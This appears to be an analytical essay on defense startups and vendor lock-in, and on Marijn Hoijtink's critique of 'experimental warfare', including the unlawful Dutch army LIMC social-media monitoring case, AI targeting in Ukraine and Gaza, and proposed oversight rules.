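The dominance of a few large contractors is the best argument for the startups. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, told arms executives at a Pentagon dinner to prepare for deep cuts. Over about two decades, mergers reduced more than 75 companies to five. Palantir had to sue the Army in 2016 before it could compete for a large intelligence system. Schwarz describes the lawsuit as a tactic for forcing open the market, but the judge ruled for Palantir, which later won the $823 million contract. If no company had been able to afford a lawsuit, the Army might have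 kept buying from the same suppliers.

The comparison with Facebook is also imperfect because Facebook's users cannot bargain with the company, and each stays because the others do. There are few armed forces, and the American military is by far the largest customer. The Pentagon can refuse to buy, demand access to the software's interfaces or pay for a second supplier. It can also make a platform dominant with a single order, without waiting for thousands of users to choose it. How concentrated the market becomes will therefore depend heavily on what officials put into the contracts, as well as on network effects.

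Armed forces could demand open technical standards. In the invented example, suppose the army had required all ten systems to use a published standard for exchanging data. A rival platform that followed the same standard could take over the existing connections, and switching might cost $2 million for testing instead of $20 million. The supplier could then raise its price by only about $2 million before the army had reason to leave. Data ownership matters too, because an army cannot easily move records that belong to its supplier or that only the supplier's software can read.

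Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Awards $20B Anduril to Deploy Lattice AI Open Architecture* describes Lattice as both "proprietary" and "open-architecture". Other companies can connect to it, but Anduril still owns it, so the open architecture does not by itself prevent lock-in. It may even strengthen lock-in, since each firm that builds on Lattice adds something the Army would lose by leaving.

The companies also want to keep more rights to their products. Schwarz cites a 2024 proposal by Sankar and two co-authors that the military loosen its demands to own the intellectual property in what it buys. She warns that, in the worst case, a supplier could hold an institution that relies on its software to ransom. Under Other Transactions, rights to data and intellectual property are negotiable, so the military's protection can vary between agreements.

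Many startups may never become important enough for armed forces to depend on them. In fiscal year 2024, production contracts that followed successful prototypes made up only about $2.2 billion of the $18 billion in Other Transactions. Some prototypes were still too new to have reached production, but most of this money still seems to pay for trials. Schwarz cites a report in *The Economist* that Anduril's software updates "are slow to arrive". González expects many of the startups to fail. Their failure would spare the military some dependence but leave the surviving companies with fewer competitors.

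The Pentagon already seems to be concentrating its purchases. Mathews (2026) reports that it is moving from small pilot projects to large commitments to a few startups, and is giving them the fixed-price deals long common among established contractors. At Fort Carson in Colorado, the U.S. Army has put Anduril in the role of a prime contractor, leading a team of companies that is equipping the 4th Infantry Division with a new command system.

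The evidence for dependence is strongest where the software has become part of routine operations. The Pentagon has made Palantir's Maven system a "program of record", which gives it long-term funding. According to the Army's announcement of the Anduril agreement, data connections already exist with "hundreds" of military systems, compared with ten in the example above. In it, the general who coordinates defenses against drones called the contract a critical step toward a common framework for making those defenses work together. If other agencies connect their equipment to Lattice for that reason, they will produce the network effect that Hoijtink and van der Kist describe.

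None of this proves that the military can't leave a platform once it depends on it. Hoijtink and van der Kist say that the military initially had reservations about becoming dependent, but they describe no case of an armed force trying to switch platforms and finding it too expensive. A steep price rise that the customer had to accept would also be good evidence of dependence. The Pentagon's decision to remove Anthropic's Claude shows that it is willing to drop a supplier, but a language model is probably easier to replace than the platform that supplies the model with data.

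The Army says that its agreement with Anduril "will not substitute for competition on any future programs". The agreement has a base period of five years, and in 2031 the Army will have to decide whether to extend it for another five. The number of companies able to take over Anduril's work by then will be a fair test of the Army's forecast.

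## What are the political consequences when companies bring Silicon Valley's way of experimenting to war?

Startups often release a product before it is finished, see where it fails and fix it in the next version. Armed forces that want startups' technology have begun to work this way too. Hoijtink worries that when a weapon or a surveillance program fails, it harms people who never agreed to the test, and that officials can deflect criticism by calling the project an experiment.

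### How a failed test leads to the next

Hoijtink argues in a 2022 article that Western officers have borrowed Silicon Valley's habit of acting fast and accepting failure because they fear that China and Russia are closing the technological gap and that Western purchasing rules are too slow to keep up. Soldiers, startups and investors form loose partnerships to try out unfinished systems, sometimes in real operations. If a test goes badly, the result still counts as useful data, and the remedy is a better test. Critics are told that the military has learned its lessons and that the next version will improve.

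Hoijtink takes the idea of an experiment that keeps itself going from scholars of development and medicine. The anthropologist Michelle Murphy studied the many pilot projects in Bangladesh in the 1970s and found that the machinery for running experiments survived regardless of the results. Vinh-Kim Nguyen described HIV treatment programs in Africa where the intervention came first and created a need for evidence in its favor, when normally evidence that a treatment works comes first and justifies the intervention. Hoijtink calls the military version the experimental way of warfare.

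All engineers learn from failure, but this becomes a problem when no result could end the project. Suppose an army tries a program that marks military trucks, and only 70 of every 100 vehicles it marks are military. If officers promised beforehand to stop the trial below 90, the program goes back to the laboratory. Without such a promise, the 30 mistakes become training data and the trial continues. Continuing wastes time on a test range, but in a war some of the 30 wrongly marked vehicles may be carrying families.

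Hoijtink shows that officers talk as if no result has to end a project. Two writers on the British Army's approach, for example, want soldiers to take risks "with a higher than normal tolerance for failure". Hoijtink doesn't compare how many failed prototypes armies dropped with how many they kept funding, which would show whether armies act the way their officers talk.

### From Leonhard's book to the Dutch field labs

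Robert Leonhard, an American lieutenant colonel, coined the term "prototype warfare" in 1998. He argued that industrial-age armies could mass-produce weapons because technology changed slowly. In the information age it would change too fast for that, so armies should field small numbers of systems tailored to particular missions. He also hoped that networked computers would let scattered units move unpredictably instead of relying on mass.

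The Pentagon returned to prototyping under President Obama, as part of a plan to keep the American lead in military technology. The US Air Force opened an office for experiments in 2016, and the US Army began Project Convergence, with experiments every two weeks and a large demonstration each year. The British Army made prototype warfare its main new approach to fighting and set up a battalion in Cyprus to try out equipment. General Mark Carleton-Smith, then head of the British Army, expected deployed operations to become "the ultimate laboratories for innovation".

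The Dutch defense ministry adopted small, quick experiments in a 2018 strategy and created "field labs", where soldiers work with startups and technical universities. According to *Innovating Algorithmic Warfare* (Gould, Hoijtink and colleagues, 2023), the budget of the army unit behind about ten of these labs grew from €250,000 in 2017 to €20 million in 2019.

The University of Antwerp's list of Hoijtink's publications includes a chapter on Dutch work with drone swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate their movements. She wrote it with Gould and Linde Arentze for the book *Beyond Ukraine*. The chapter's subtitle places swarm technology within a "Dutch military-industrial-commercial complex". That makes Dutch swarm work a more natural case for studying companies' influence than the case Hoijtink has documented in most detail, where the army took the lead.

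### The Land Information Manoeuvre Centre

In late 2019 a Dutch army intelligence unit wanted to practice collecting and analyzing material from the live internet, including social media. Defense ministry lawyers objected. The army has a broad mandate to gather such data on operations abroad, but in peacetime at home it needs a formal request from another public body and an exemption from privacy rules. The pandemic gave the army a way around these limits. A week after the government announced the first lockdown in March 2020, the army moved the unit's staff into a new Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC), whose commander told them to prepare for experiments.

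Some of LIMC's work was useful, such as figures on infections and intensive care beds. From June it also wrote weekly reports on disinformation. It followed opponents of vaccination and 5G phone masts, supporters of the QAnon conspiracy theory, and the Dutch Black Lives Matter movement. One special report covered a planned demonstration in The Hague against coronavirus measures. LIMC's mailing list grew to 94 addresses, including the national police and the government's counterterrorism coordinator.

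LIMC followed public opinion with Meltwater, a commercial program designed to track what customers think of products. An analyst entered search terms, such as "lockdown", and received a cloud of related words and a score for whether people's reactions were positive or negative. To calculate the score, the program had to collect comments from people's Facebook profiles, and under European privacy law collecting them is enough to count as processing personal data. LIMC's staff believed they were handling no personal data because the analyst did not read individual posts.

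The legal problem went beyond privacy. The Dutch constitution gives the government supreme authority over the armed forces, so a unit may assist civilian authorities only after a formal request and the government's approval. LIMC started work without either. The counterterrorism coordinator did submit a request, but the ministry's policy department declined to approve it. An independent commission chaired by Harm Brouwer, the Onderzoekscommissie LIMC, concluded that the deployment would have been unlawful even if LIMC had processed no personal data. Its report, *Grondslag gezocht* ("Legal basis wanted"), also gives the best estimate of how much LIMC collected. In 87 reports, LIMC's staff named about 50 people, including politicians, researchers and participants in public debate. The commission found no sign that they had searched for particular individuals or kept profiles, and it judged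 the scale of the processing "limited". It could not be sure, because nobody had preserved the data from the monitoring program.

Gould and colleagues put it more strongly, writing that LIMC "unlawfully tracked and algorithmically predicted" citizens' sentiment and behavior. Their account is more valuable for showing how officers overcame objections. It draws on more than 400 emails, minutes and orders that the ministry released after a freedom of information request. Lawyers called the legal basis "razor thin at best", and increasingly senior officers asked them to be more constructive. In August 2020 ministry officials told LIMC to stop sending reports to outsiders. Two months later the army's commander approved resources for a permanent center.

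The newspaper *NRC Handelsblad* exposed LIMC in November 2020, under a headline about the army keeping an eye on its own population. Ank Bijleveld, then defense minister, stopped LIMC's data collection and analysis on November 27.

### Did the word "experiment" protect it?

Bijleveld answered questions from parliament by stressing that LIMC was experimental, which Hoijtink reads as a claim that it needed no legal basis. Belhaj, a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, disagreed and said that the ministry had rolled out a military operation on Dutch soil under the guise of an experiment. In May 2021 Bijleveld apologized to the people whose statements LIMC had collected, and parliament demanded the independent inquiry. According to Hoijtink, Bijleveld also admitted that the army had used the pandemic as a pretext, because it could not test the technology in combat at the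 time.

These events count against Hoijtink's 2022 claim that the experimental way of warfare is "largely insulated from critique". A year later, she and her co-authors conceded that presenting LIMC as an experiment was "only partly successful" in calming the public. The case does not test her narrower claim that experiments continue despite evidence that they don't work, because poor reports were not the reason LIMC was closed. The military leadership praised its results, and even Brouwer's commission found the hospital figures useful.

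Hoijtink's argument is stronger on what outlasted LIMC. The commission concluded that the armed forces were stuck between existing rules and new threats, and it recommended changing the rules. Gould and colleagues object that this would make the law more flexible when the military should instead accept more constraint. Their objection is only partly fair, because the commission's first lesson was that the armed forces must never deploy themselves.

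Kajsa Ollongren, who was defense minister when the report came out, accepted its conclusions. In her reply to parliament, Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2023), she called the deployment fundamentally wrong. She announced a study of whether soldiers could train in a closed simulation with invented personal data, which would need no separate legal basis. If the army had pursued that option in 2019, it might have been able to practice without collecting anyone's comments. The ambition remained, however, and a later letter from the Ministerie van Defensie reports outside authors' view that the constitution gives the armed forces a broad mandate to prepare for such work.

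LIMC is much better evidence of how the military thinks than of how much power companies have. Officers started the project, chose its targets and pushed it past the lawyers. Meltwater supplied a tool that a single analyst operated, and a Dutch think tank offered the use of its data laboratory. A company's main contribution was a product that seemed to offer a way around the law.

### Ukraine as a testing ground

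Companies play a larger part in Hoijtink's 2025 essay in the collection by Csernatoni and colleagues. Mykhailo Fedorov, as Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, said he wanted to make his country "the world's tech R&D lab", and the US military has also called Ukraine its laboratory. Eric Schmidt's White Stork is among the companies testing drones there, and Project Maven now supports Ukraine's operations. Hoijtink acknowledges that armies have always experimented, often on colonized people, and that their current enthusiasm for experimenting "predates and goes beyond" their relations with Silicon Valley. Aid agencies and doctors have adopted similar methods.

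Hoijtink warns that developing a technology merges with using it. If engineers alter a drone between attacks, there may never be a moment when it is finished and someone has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. She also warns that war merges with peacetime. If armies believe they can stay ahead only by testing in real wars, they need wars to test in, and war becomes "endless and everywhere".

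The warning about development is well supported. Klaudia Klonowska, a legal scholar who wrote her dissertation on AI experiments in defense, told the University of Amsterdam that engineers work alongside commanders and constantly update a system's data, models and interface. She says this "tinkering", as she calls it, is necessary, but that updated systems usually can't be tested adequately and a small change in the code can have large consequences.

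The warning about endless war is much more speculative. Ukraine is fighting because Russia invaded it, and Hoijtink does not show that any government started or prolonged a war to test technology. A footnote to her 2022 article better supports a smaller claim, that armies may send their riskiest experiments to places where the law protects local people less. The Dutch army has openly said that it wants to try new technology in conflict settings, such as Operation Flintlock in the Sahel, partly because it faces fewer legal restrictions there.

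Defenders of rapid testing reply that waiting is dangerous too. If Russian forces learn to jam a drone's radio link, a two-year purchase leaves Ukrainian soldiers without a working drone in the meantime. In the speech *Toespraak staatssecretaris Boswijk bij International Catholic Legislators Network te Rome*, Dutch state secretary Boswijk (2026) describes meeting Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces and was a businessman until the full-scale invasion of 2022. People in Brovdi's position did not choose the war as an opportunity to experiment. Hoijtink's essay does not weigh the lives lost to slow procurement against those that early testing puts at risk.

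The defenders' argument is strongest for Ukraine. American companies and Western armies that learn from the front do not face the same danger and have more time to test at home. LIMC had an urgent reason to count hospital beds in 2020, but the emergency did not require the army to practice on citizens' opinions.

In 2025 the journal *Samenleving en politiek* also published "Oorlog als proeftuin voor militaire AI" ("War as a testing ground for military AI"), which the University of Antwerp lists among Hoijtink's works.

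### Who answers for civilian harm?

In her interview on the Dutch radio station BNR, Hoijtink discussed Gaza as well as Ukraine. According to Utrecht University's summary, she said that AI speeds up attacks, reduces human control and widens the destruction, and that responsibility for harm to civilians is shifted to the technology.

A 2024 article she wrote with Gould and Arentze suggests how this can happen. As Utrecht University's *From Human to Data Point to a Target of Kamikaze Drones* summarizes it, Israeli intelligence officers reported having 20 seconds to decide whether a computer-generated target was legitimate. An officer can check very little in that time. After a mistaken strike, the officer can blame the program, while its engineers can reply that a human approved the target.

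The summary also gives a figure of 39,324 dead in what it calls an "AI-driven war". That figure covers the whole war up to that point, so it can't show how many people died because of AI. To work that out, researchers would need to know which targets the officers would have attacked without the software, and how carefully they would have checked them. Such research would have to follow the chain of events named in the title of a co-written 2026 article, "Tracing algorithmic harm: from innovation to deployment and impact on civilians".

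A state cannot legally hand its responsibility to a program. Klonowska points out that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, binds states and does not apply directly to companies, although companies' design choices affect whether soldiers can obey it. In practice, people lose the ability to establish who made a mistake in an attack, especially if the software has since changed.

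### What rules would meet her concerns?

Hoijtink has not drawn up detailed rules. In 2022 she asked researchers to examine the harm and aftermath of military experiments and the people who bear them. She comes closest to a legal proposal in a blog post, *Technologies That Kill and the Companies That Design Them* (Hoijtink and Jaarsma, 2025), which argues that legal scholars concentrate too much on how armies use AI. It calls for more attention to earlier stages, including the design process, the culture of the organizations involved and the role of private firms.

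Others have made more specific suggestions. *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, warns governments not to expect companies to turn humanitarian law into technical requirements or testing standards, because the duty to respect that law rests with states. This is compatible with Hoijtink and Jaarsma's view, since a government that writes its own tests still has to know how a company designed the product.

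The Onderzoekscommissie LIMC proposed that the ministry require a plan for each experiment with information technology, setting out the risks, the safeguards and the order of the steps. With such a plan, LIMC's commanders would have had to face the missing legal basis at the start. It would not fully address Hoijtink's point about failure, because officers could plan one round of experiments after another. To address that, the plan would also have to specify a result at which they must stop, and someone outside the unit would have to judge whether they had reached it.

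Software that keeps changing is harder to review for legality. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether new weapons are lawful, but a single check is of little use once engineers rewrite the software. Repeating the whole review after every repair could ground Ukraine's drones. A sensible compromise would be a standard test for small changes and a new review whenever an update affects what the system can select or attack. This rule would not have covered LIMC, which was not a weapon, so surveillance experiments also need privacy lawyers who can stop them.

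Public disclosure also has limits, because publishing a weapon's faults would help the enemy. A ministry could still tell parliament that an experiment exists, what its legal basis is and which companies take part, and afterward report any known harm to civilians. Bijleveld had not known the full scope of LIMC's work, and the commission found that officials told her about the legal problems too late. If the minister had to approve each such experiment, officials would have to raise those problems before it began.
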